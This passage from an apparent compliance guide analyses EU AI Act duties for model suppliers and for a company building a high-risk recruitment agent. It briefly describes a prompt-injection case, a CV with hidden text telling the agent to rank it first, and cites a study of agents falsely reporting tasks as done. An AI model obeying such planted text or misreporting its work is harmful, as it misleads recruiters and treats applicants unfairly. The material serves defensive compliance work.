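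Signatories should proactively give downstream providers the part of the form meant for them. They also promise to provide additional information on request if a downstream provider needs it to understand the model and comply with the Act. They must do so within a reasonable time and "no later than 14 days of receiving the request save for exceptional circumstances". The AI Office sets the deadline for its own requests. National authorities submit their requests through the AI Office, which limits them to what is strictly necessary for their supervisory work, such as checking a high-risk system built on another company's model.

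When a model changes, the signatory updates the documentation and keeps the earlier versions until "10 years after the model has been placed on the market". But it promises customers only the most recent version. If the Utrecht company wants to prove in 2030 what its supplier told it in 2027, it needs its own dated copies. The form has fields for the date of the last update and the version number, which makes this easier.

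Signatories must also publish contact details for these requests. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* has a form for requesting model documentation or making a copyright complaint. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is a page for authorities and downstream providers. Customers can therefore quickly find where to send a request, but these pages don't show how useful the answers are.

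### Who has signed, and what a signature proves

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list. It announced in 2025 that it would not sign, claiming that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025).

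The Act applies equally to companies that do not sign the Code. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, and xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. The Act does not explain what would be adequate. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. This suggests that the Office will compare other methods with the Code, so it would be sensible for a non-signatory to explain where its records differ from the form and why.

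The 14-day limit for answering a downstream provider comes from the Code, and Article 53 sets no deadline. A company that builds on a model from a non-signatory, such as Meta or xAI, would therefore need to put a response time in its contract.

Article 53(4) grants a presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards. Such a presumption would oblige an authority to start by assuming that the provider complies. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reads the Act this way, and the Code supports that reading by stating that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, states that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity.

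The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the Union, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool, but that assessment did not cover the companies that signed it.

A customer should treat a supplier's signature as a promise to produce certain records, and should keep the records themselves on file for the exact model it uses.

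### Extra duties for systemic-risk models

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, and therefore classifies it as a systemic-risk model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate the argument. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, which customers can use to check their supplier's duties.

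artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Annex XI also requires a detailed description of its evaluation methods and results. As under Article 53, a provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

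Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter set out their general approach in a Safety and Security Framework. Before placing a model on the market, they also give the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, the systemic risks they assessed, their safeguards and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The report should therefore explain a decision, not just list test scores.

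Several parts of the chapter concern agents, and the European Commission cites Measure 5.1 and Appendices 1.3 and 3.2 as examples. Appendix 1.3 covers a model's capacity to operate autonomously and plan over long periods, its access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that these sources of risk include coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems, and that providers have to test models in ways that elicit their capabilities in practice. A developer that tested a model only as a chatbot, but sells it for agents that run code, would struggle to meet that requirement. Measure 5.1 mentions ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying the models involved and monitoring incidents.

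These provisions require the developer to examine agent behaviour before a customer builds anything. However, they focus on systemic risks, which the chapter lists as ranging from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided does not measure how often it makes routine errors, such as scheduling an interview in the wrong calendar.

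Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who is responsible for systemic risk inside the provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, interprets it and offers a checklist for its first measure. Providers must define and assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising, at board level, how the company manages systemic risk |
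| Risk ownership | Managing the risks of particular models, for example as head of research or product |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work |
| Risk assurance | Giving the board an internal or external opinion on whether the process is adequate |

The Framework has to describe this allocation of responsibilities. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. The study draws on the Code's wording and purpose, on EU law and on practice in other safety-critical industries. Budgets, access rights and minutes of a meeting where the assurance team challenged a release would be more convincing evidence that the allocation works than an organisation chart.

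Neither Article 55 nor the Code entitles a customer to the full Framework or Model Report. The Code commits signatories to publishing summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and signatories may remove sensitive details. A customer can use a published summary to see whether the developer tested the model with tools. Before relying on the summary, the customer should check that it describes the model version they use and similar safeguards.

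### What the builder of a high-risk agent still lacks

From December 2027, the Utrecht company will need a technical file for its recruitment agent. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the file's contents, starting with the agent's intended purpose, its version and relation to earlier versions, its interactions with other AI systems and any requirements for version updates. The Annex XII information helps the company describe the model inside the agent, but is much less useful for showing that the agent works.

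| What the company needs | The closest item in Annex XII | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use error rates | How the model interacts with outside software | How often it picks the wrong tool or enters wrong data |
| Notice of model changes | Relevant software versions | Advance warning and time to retest |
| Test results for recruitment | Tasks the model is meant to perform | Performance on real vacancies and applications |
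| Evidence on discrimination | Type, origin and curation of data | Measured differences between groups of applicants |
| Known failures | None | Conditions in which the model becomes unreliable |

The company can argue that it is entitled to more than this list. Annex XII is a minimum, and Article 53 separately requires the information to give builders a good understanding of the model's limitations. Builders could hardly understand the limitations of a model sold for agents without knowing how often it misuses tools. The Code's commitment to additional information also supports this argument.

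The developer could reasonably reply that error rates depend on the tools, instructions and software the customer chooses to put around the model, and that some results may be trade secrets. It could also argue that the duty refers to both a good understanding of the model and compliance with the Act, while the high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply yet. This last argument is weak, because a company must prepare its file before those rules apply and needs to choose a suitable model even earlier.

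The Utrecht company has the strongest claim to general tool-use results and known failures that the developer has already documented, because the developer can share them with little effort and the company could not easily reproduce them. Its claim is weakest for tests on job applications. The company chose that purpose, knows its customers' vacancies and controls the finished agent, so it should run those tests itself. Evidence on discrimination needs input from both, since the developer knows what it did to the training data and only the Utrecht company can measure how the agent ranks people.

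A provider must keep its documentation up to date, but neither Article 53 nor Annex XII requires it to warn customers before changing the model. An updated form could arrive after the agent has ranked hundreds of applicants with the new model. The company should therefore negotiate a notice period and continued access to the old version while it retests. If the developer refuses, the company can at least record the model's identifier with each test and check regularly whether the identifier has changed.

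The company has the best chance of getting these things before it signs the supply contract. It should ask for existing tool-use results along with the model version, settings and tools the developer used, because without those details it cannot compare the developer's error rate with the company's own results. A refusal is also worth keeping on file to explain why the company ran more tests itself or chose another supplier, but it will not excuse a missing test when the high-risk rules apply.

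A company that builds on a finished assistant may also have difficulty getting the Annex XII information. The model's developer could argue that only the assistant's maker integrates the model, and that only the maker can request the information. The company would then depend on the maker to pass it on, so their contract should require the maker to do so.

### Complaining to the AI Office

A downstream provider that does not receive the information it is owed can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, explains the procedure. The channel covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by model providers, including failures to supply documentation, publish the training summary or report serious incidents.

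The complainant emails a signed form in any official EU language. The complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged breach. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* reproduces the minimum information the law requires, including the model provider's contact point, the relevant facts and the provisions concerned. The AI Office issues a reference number and tells the complainant if the matter is outside its remit. The Commission's instructions set no deadline for a decision.

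The complaint channel is not anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused provider can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for 10 years after closing the case. A small company may hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on. There is an anonymous whistleblower tool, but it is for individuals with a professional connection to the provider, not for companies seeking documents.

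A complaint is most likely to succeed if it concerns an item that Annex XII names, such as the acceptable use policy or the maximum input size. A complaint about missing tool-use error rates would test the broader duty to explain the model's limitations. A complaint about a model change without notice would probably fail unless the documentation was also out of date. In each case, the company needs a copy of its request showing the date sent, the supplier's reply and a short explanation of which duty it could not meet without the information.

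## What must the provider of a high-risk agent be able to show?

The company that sells a high-risk agent has to prove itself that the finished product meets the Act's requirements, however much the model supplier discloses. These requirements start to apply to the Utrecht company's recruitment agent on 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that the July 2026 changes left most of the requirements' wording intact.

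Six articles determine most of what the provider must prepare before sale. Articles 12 and 14, on logging and human oversight, belong to the same set, but proving compliance with them raises separate problems.

| Duty | Record that proves it | What an agent makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | List of risks, the measures against each, and reasons for accepting what remains | The agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned |
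| Data governance (Article 10) | Origin, preparation, gaps and bias checks for each data set | Another company holds the model's training data |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | One file that links each requirement to its evidence | Model, prompts, tools and memory all shape behaviour and can change separately |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Dated instructions stating purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight measures | Customers connect different tools, so the stated accuracy may not hold |
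| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Signed test reports, attack tests and access settings | Results vary from run to run, and outsiders can plant instructions in what the agent reads |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written procedures, and proof that staff follow them | Much of the product depends on a supplier's decisions |

### Risks when the agent chooses its own tools

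Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the agent's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

The provider has to consider both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other systems. A recruiter who asks the agent which applicants are likely to become pregnant is misusing it. If the recruiter asks for an ordinary shortlist and the agent looks up the applicants on social media without being told to, the recruiter has still used it as intended. This is arguably a risk of normal use, so the provider cannot blame the customer for it.

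Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps can carry out a task in up to *k*ⁿ ways. With six steps, the maximum is one million ways for ten tools and over 11 million for fifteen, so the provider cannot test every path.

The company can instead work backwards from the harm. Any path a recruitment agent might take ends in one of a few kinds of action, such as reading a record, saving a ranking, changing a calendar or sending a message. For each kind, the company can write down the worst plausible outcome and what prevents it.

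This only works if the set of tools is fixed. Nannini and colleagues argue that if an agent can find and connect to new tools while it runs, the conformity assessment describes a list of tools that may already be out of date. They add that a provider can only make Article 25's written agreements with suppliers it knows in advance. The provider of a high-risk agent would therefore do well to approve each tool individually and block the rest.

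Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider can therefore leave some remote scenarios out of its planning, but rarely those involving a tool it could remove from the agent.

### Permissions the model cannot override

Nannini and colleagues argue that the software connecting an agent to other systems should withhold any ability the agent must not use. An agent that summarises emails, for example, would be able to read the inbox but not send or delete anything. They do not regard an instruction never to delete emails as a security control, because a model may not follow it, particularly if someone has manipulated the model's input.

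They derive this from the cybersecurity rule in Article 15(5), which they cite as Article 15(4). The rule requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. But the Act does not mention permissions, and it requires only security measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks.

Article 9 offers firmer support because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Withholding a permission the agent does not need is nearly always feasible, so a provider that relies on a written instruction instead would struggle to justify that choice.

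The evidence for these limits is a dated export of the access settings for each tool, with the name of the person who approved them. For the Utrecht agent, the export might show that the agent can see when managers are free but not what their meetings are about, and can write only to applicants for the vacancy in question. It should also show that the agent cannot open records closed to the recruiter it works for. The company should add a test in which someone tells the agent to do something forbidden and the connected system refuses.

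Access settings do not show that an agent uses its permissions well. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues that describes agents doing harm with only their legitimate access. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the agent to rank the CV first, and the agent would need no extra permission to obey. The company therefore also needs results from tests with manipulated CVs.

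The Spanish data protection authority's guidance of February 2026, which the same paper describes, gives a rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. A recruitment agent that reads strangers' CVs and sends rejections on its own arguably does all three. If the Utrecht company wants to sell it in that form, its risk file will need a strong justification for combining them.

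### Test results that vary from run to run

An agent's language model can choose different tools, or rank the candidate differently, each time it processes the same application. The Act allows for some variation, since Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. Annex IV requires test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Neither sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of runs.

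A report that an agent passed its tests is therefore of little use unless it gives the number of runs and failures. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the tester can only be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so a hundred clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. To show that the agent sends fewer than one wrong rejection per thousand, the company needs about 3,000 clean runs.

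Small error rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. The company should therefore test whole tasks as well as individual tool calls.

The provider should report the number of different applications separately from the number of runs. Running 30 applications 100 times each produces 3,000 runs, but these provide little evidence of how the agent treats applicants outside those 30. The repeats are still useful because they show whether an applicant's place on the shortlist depends on chance.

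Suppose the company sets a limit of 0.2% for emails to the wrong applicant and finds four in 3,000 runs. The observed rate of 0.13% is below the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be 0.3%, even if the runs were independent. The company should either run more tests or explain why it accepts that uncertainty.

The provider needs to report the model version, settings, prompts and tools used for each result, because changing any of them can change the outcome. It should report failure rates for serious errors separately, since an overall rate would hide a few misdirected rejections among thousands of correct calendar entries. Testers should also check the mailbox and calendar themselves instead of relying on the agent's report. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not.

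Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system and to test for potentially discriminatory effects. Agreement with past hiring decisions would be a poor measure on its own, because an agent could score well by copying the recruiters' biases.

The provider must give customers some of these figures. Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions for use must state the agent's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. If the Utrecht company tested its agent with only two calendar systems, the instructions should name them, so that a hospital using a different system knows the figures may not apply.

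### Training data that belong to someone else

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for bias and gaps and be able to explain where the data came from. The Utrecht company cannot do this for the data that a Californian developer used to train a language model.

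It is unclear whether the provider of an agent built on another company's model must meet the quality rules for training data. Article 10(6) applies those rules only to testing data when a system is developed "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". A company that only writes prompts and connects tools can argue that it trains nothing. An authority could reply that the agent depends on a trained model, and that Article 10(1) does not distinguish by who trained it.

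The company's reading is more convincing. Article 10(6) refers to how the provider developed the system, and Annex IV covers the use of other companies' pre-trained systems by requiring providers to describe how they used, integrated or modified them. The opposite reading would make almost every builder vouch for data it cannot inspect. But no court has settled the point, so the company should keep the supplier's description of the training data and a record of any questions the supplier refused to answer.

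The exemption would not cover data the company uses to train the model further. Nannini and colleagues note that agents constantly produce new data, such as conversation records and user feedback, which may later influence their behaviour. They recommend a procedure for deciding when this data becomes training data. If the Utrecht company uses recruiters' corrections to fine-tune the model, for example, it has to examine those corrections for bias.

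The provider's test data must also reflect the setting in which customers will use the agent. For a Dutch hospital, that means applications in Dutch for nursing and medical posts, including some from people with foreign diplomas. Good tests can partly make up for the provider never having seen the training data. For example, they can show that the agent ranks older applicants lower, but not why.

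Testing for discrimination may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The July 2026 amendments moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a and extended it beyond providers of high-risk systems. According to the amending Regulation's recitals, the data may still be used only where strictly necessary, and providers may rely on the permission before the high-risk rules start.

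The company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict and document access to the ethnicity data, delete them afterwards and not pass them to anyone else. The ban on sharing is a problem if the model runs on the supplier's servers, so the company would probably have to keep the ethnicity labels on its own systems and match them to the model's rankings only after receiving those rankings.

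### Quality management

Article 17 requires written policies and procedures on 13 subjects, including testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. These policies and procedures must be proportionate to the size of the company.

Two of these subjects deserve particular attention from an agent's provider. The provider needs a procedure for managing modifications that covers new prompts and tools as well as new code. It also needs measures to secure its supplies, which for an agent could mean having a tested alternative in case the supplier withdraws the model.

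Written procedures are weak evidence if nobody follows them. The company can provide better evidence with a release record that shows which tests it ran on the released version, what failed and who approved the release.

### From the finished file to the market

The Utrecht company may assess its own agent because Article 43 prescribes internal control for every area of Annex III except biometrics. Under this procedure, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and the technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It then verifies that the agent's development and post-market monitoring match the documentation.

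No outsider has to read the file before the agent goes on sale, so the result depends heavily on who checks it. The company would be wise to choose someone who did not build the agent and has the authority to stop its release.

Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications (technical rules adopted by the Commission). Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. The body can demand further tests or run them itself, and as a last resort it can seek access to the trained model and its parameters. A company that rents its model from a supplier cannot grant that access alone, so it should arrange for it in the supply contract.

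An agent covered by a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, goes through that law's assessment procedure, which then includes the AI Act's requirements. The same procedure applies if the agent also falls under Annex III. Notified bodies under these product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Act's rules for such products start to apply.

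After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and so assumes responsibility for compliance. The declaration identifies the system and the person who signed. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with EU data protection law. Whoever signs for the recruitment agent therefore needs to have seen evidence of data protection compliance as well as the AI Act file.

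An agent that customers use online carries a digital CE marking, which must be easy for them to reach through the agent's interface or a machine-readable code. Before sale, the provider also registers itself and the agent in the EU database. Providers register systems for critical infrastructure in national registers instead.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies for ten years after the system goes on the market. The model's supplier will probably have retired the model long before that period ends, and nobody will be able to repeat the tests. The provider should therefore keep the inputs and outputs of important tests as well as the scores, as far as data protection law allows.

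### The twelve-step compliance sequence

Nannini and colleagues divide the compliance work into twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11. They do not always separate what the Act requires from what they consider good practice, so the last column of the table shows the difference.

| Step | What the provider does | Does the AI Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decides whether the product is an AI system, and how many it contains | No separate record |
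| 1 | Identifies the GPAI model and obtains its documentation | Not expressly, but Annex IV requires a description of third-party components |
| 2 | Classifies the system | Yes, but written reasons only for a system that relies on the Article 6(3) exception |
| 3 | Sets up quality management | Yes, Article 17 |
| 4 | Sets up risk management | Yes, Article 9 |
| 5 | Organises data governance | Yes, Article 10 |
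| 6 | Builds in logging, transparency and human oversight | Yes, Articles 12 to 14 |
| 7 | Secures the agent against attack | Yes, Article 15, though the paper's specific controls are recommendations |
| 8 | Checks whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies | No, but that law binds independently |
| 9 | Maps other relevant laws | No, but those laws also bind independently |
| 10 | Assesses conformity, signs the declaration and registers the system | Yes, Articles 43, 47 and 49 |
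| 11 | Monitors the agent after sale and detects drift | Monitoring yes, Article 72; regular snapshots and drift thresholds are recommendations |

For steps 3 to 7, the paper also names draft European standards, whose use is voluntary. The order of the steps is also a recommendation, since the Act only requires the provider to finish the documentation, assessment and registration before sale. A company with a year left might start with steps 1 and 5, because negotiating with a supplier and collecting good test data are likely to take the longest.

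Step 0 matters more for agents than for most software. If one agent delegates work to three specialist agents, the provider may have one AI system or four, depending on whether it also sells the specialists separately. The number of systems determines how many conformity assessments the provider needs.

Step 8 concerns the EU's law on the cybersecurity of connected hardware and software. The law's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities has applied since 11 September 2026. Its remaining product requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment systems. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent sold purely as a web service may fall outside the cybersecurity law.

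The paper wrongly describes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as "already binding". When it appeared in April 2026, the requirements were not due to apply until August, and the July amendments have since postponed them. The paper's conclusion about high-risk agents with untraceable drift is therefore a warning for when the requirements start to apply, and selling such an agent today does not breach Articles 9 to 15.

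### Costs and relief for smaller companies

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. The estimate covers only additional costs and assumes the system is already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, as a medical device manufacturer's system might be. The article names no Commission document and gives no breakdown, so the figures are hard to check.

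Mills adds that systems outside such rules will cost more. The Utrecht company sells recruitment software and may have no quality management system to build on, so it should treat the estimate as a minimum. It is also unclear whether the figures include thousands of test runs, or repeating those runs whenever the supplier changes the model. A second agent should cost less because it can share the company's quality management system.

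The July 2026 amendments extended some relief to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Both groups may provide the information Annex IV requires on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

SMEs may also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. Previously, only microenterprises could do so. Notified bodies must also take SMEs' size and needs into account when setting fees. Small companies must still comply with Articles 9 to 15. They may describe their tests more briefly, but they need as many test runs without a failure as a large company to show the same failure rate.

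## Do standards, certificates and audits count as proof?

A company that assesses its own agent has to decide how many test runs are enough, how strict its failure limits should be and what its procedures must cover. The Act leaves most of these choices open. The EU intends harmonised standards to provide the missing detail, and following such a standard gives a provider a legal advantage that no private certificate offers.

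### The presumption of conformity

Since 1985, the EU has limited many of its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. It then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

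Without a standard, the Utrecht company has to explain to an authority why its version of human oversight satisfies the Act. The presumption means that if the company follows a standard, it has to show that it did so, and the authority has to explain why that was not enough. Under Article 79, an authority can trace a breach to shortcomings in the standard itself, so the Commission goes too far when it writes that manufacturers who rely on such standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Article 82 also lets an authority demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

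The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. In its 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission applies it to systems that follow "harmonised standards or parts thereof", so a provider that follows part of a standard gets the presumption for that part. Following a standard on data quality would not help to show that a recruiter can overrule the agent.

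Private organisations write the standards, and the Commission takes responsibility for a standard only when it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Until then, even a finished standard has no legal effect under the Act. The European Parliament and the member states can still object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. A provider should therefore note which edition it followed and check from time to time that the reference has not been restricted or withdrawn.

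Following a standard is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that providers may instead interpret the Act themselves, with the help of guides or legal opinions, but they then get no presumption of conformity.

Article 42 adds two narrower presumptions of conformity that do not depend on harmonised standards. One covers part of the data rules, for systems trained and tested on data that reflect the setting in which customers will use them. The other covers cybersecurity, for systems certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference is published in the Official Journal.

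### EN 18286, the first standard to qualify

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard with a reference in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the reference on 19 October.

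CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system. The standard applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), a notice from the British standards body BSI, links the standard to the quality management duty in Article 17.

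The Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The Commission evidently believes a standard can also give a presumption for Article 17, because it has assessed an international standard for that purpose. Authorities will probably take the same view. But a provider should check which requirements the implementing decision names, and should not assume that EN 18286 helps with risk management or accuracy.

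*prEN 18286*, the draft that CEN and CENELEC released for public comment, gives an idea of the standard's structure. The table lists topics from the draft's opening chapters and what an assessor might ask the Utrecht company to produce for each.

| Topic in the draft | Evidence an assessor might look for |
|---|---|
| Identifying regulatory requirements | A dated list of the laws that apply to the agent, updated after the July 2026 amendments |
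| Scope of the quality management system | A statement that covers the recruitment agent and the prompts, tools and model it depends on |
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | A decision on which standards to follow and how to handle changes to the agent |
| Documented information | Version histories, and proof that staff work from the current procedure |
| Roles, responsibility and authorities | The name of the person who can stop a release, and an occasion when they did |

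A good assessor would also pick a real event and trace it through the records. Suppose the Californian developer replaced its model in March. The Utrecht company should be able to produce the notice it received, the tests it repeated, the approval and the updated technical file, all with plausible dates. If the file still describes the old model, the company has a procedure for managing changes but isn't following it.

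The presumption will have little practical use for a recruitment agent before December 2027, when Article 17 starts to apply. There is still good reason to set up the quality management system earlier, because a two-week-old system has almost no records to show that anyone follows it.

### The standards still missing

CEN and CENELEC were still working on the other requested standards in October 2026, so none of these drafts could give a presumption.

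| Subject | Draft | Articles it is meant to support |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 |

About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. Progress since then has been slow, partly because of disputes inside the committee. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance. He thinks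 these debates reflect a tension between speed and technical quality.

If the standards are late again, the Commission can issue guidance or adopt common specifications. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission was already drafting guidance in case the standards miss the 2027 deadline. Guidance would tell providers what the Commission expects but, unlike common specifications, would not give them a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, the Commission was not planning any common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

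Until a standard is final, a provider can use the draft as a checklist. The provider should record which version it used, since the final text may differ, and be ready to justify each choice on its merits.

### Will the standards cover agents?

Little is publicly known about how the drafts treat agents. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within participating organisations, although anyone may comment on a draft during its public enquiry.

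The standards may not cover agents in much detail. The Commission's request follows the articles of the Act, which do not distinguish agents from other AI systems. The checklist the Commission uses to review standards also calls for reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices. Such tests suit a classifier that gives the same answer each time, but for an agent only a failure rate over many runs is reproducible, and someone has to choose the tasks, tools and acceptable rate. A standard that leaves these choices to the provider gives little guidance on the hardest part of testing an agent.

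The argument for general standards is that an agent is an AI system, so a rule about controlling changes or testing accuracy applies to it even if the rule doesn't mention agents. General standards also stay relevant for longer, which matters when drafting takes years and agents change every few months. CEN and CENELEC present EN 18286 as a general standard for every sector, which others in the suite will complement.

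This argument works well for quality management, where a new tool is one more change to approve. It is weaker for accuracy and cybersecurity, where the meaning of a result depends on the test method. If the accuracy standard covered only single answers, the Utrecht company could follow it exactly and still know little about how often its agent completes a 20-step task correctly. The company could then claim the presumption for what the standard covers, but would itself have to justify its tests of whole tasks.

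### The Ombudsman's request for more openness

Secrecy in the drafting of AI standards led Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, to complain to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group said a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

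The Commission replied that it had no official statistics on who takes part, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This does not settle the complaint, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and the headcount does not show who does most of the drafting. The Commission also argued that companies should play a central role because they have the expertise and will use the standards. That argument is reasonable for choosing a method of measuring accuracy, but less convincing for deciding how much bias in a recruitment agent is acceptable, since the people affected are applicants.

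In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). Two days later, she announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work on AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission already had an occasion to act on this, because by early October it had proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the current one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

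The request does not affect the legal status of EN 18286. The public also has better access to a finished standard than to a draft. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and the Commission accepts that a standard forms part of EU law once its reference is in the Official Journal. A rejected applicant or a small supplier can therefore ask the Commission for access to EN 18286, but will find it harder to learn the reasons for a particular rule.

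### Certifying an organisation is different from assessing a product

An auditor who certifies a management system examines how an organisation works by reading its procedures, interviewing staff and checking a sample of records. A product assessor tests the product or checks someone else's tests of it against the legal requirements.

Checking a company's procedures and checking its agent can give opposite results. Suppose the Utrecht company's procedure requires a test for age discrimination before each release. The company runs the test, finds that the agent ranks older applicants much lower, and records a manager's decision to release it anyway. An auditor who only checks whether staff followed the procedure may find nothing wrong, but the agent could still breach the Act. A small company might also build a fair and accurate agent but breach Article 17 because it has almost no written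 procedures.

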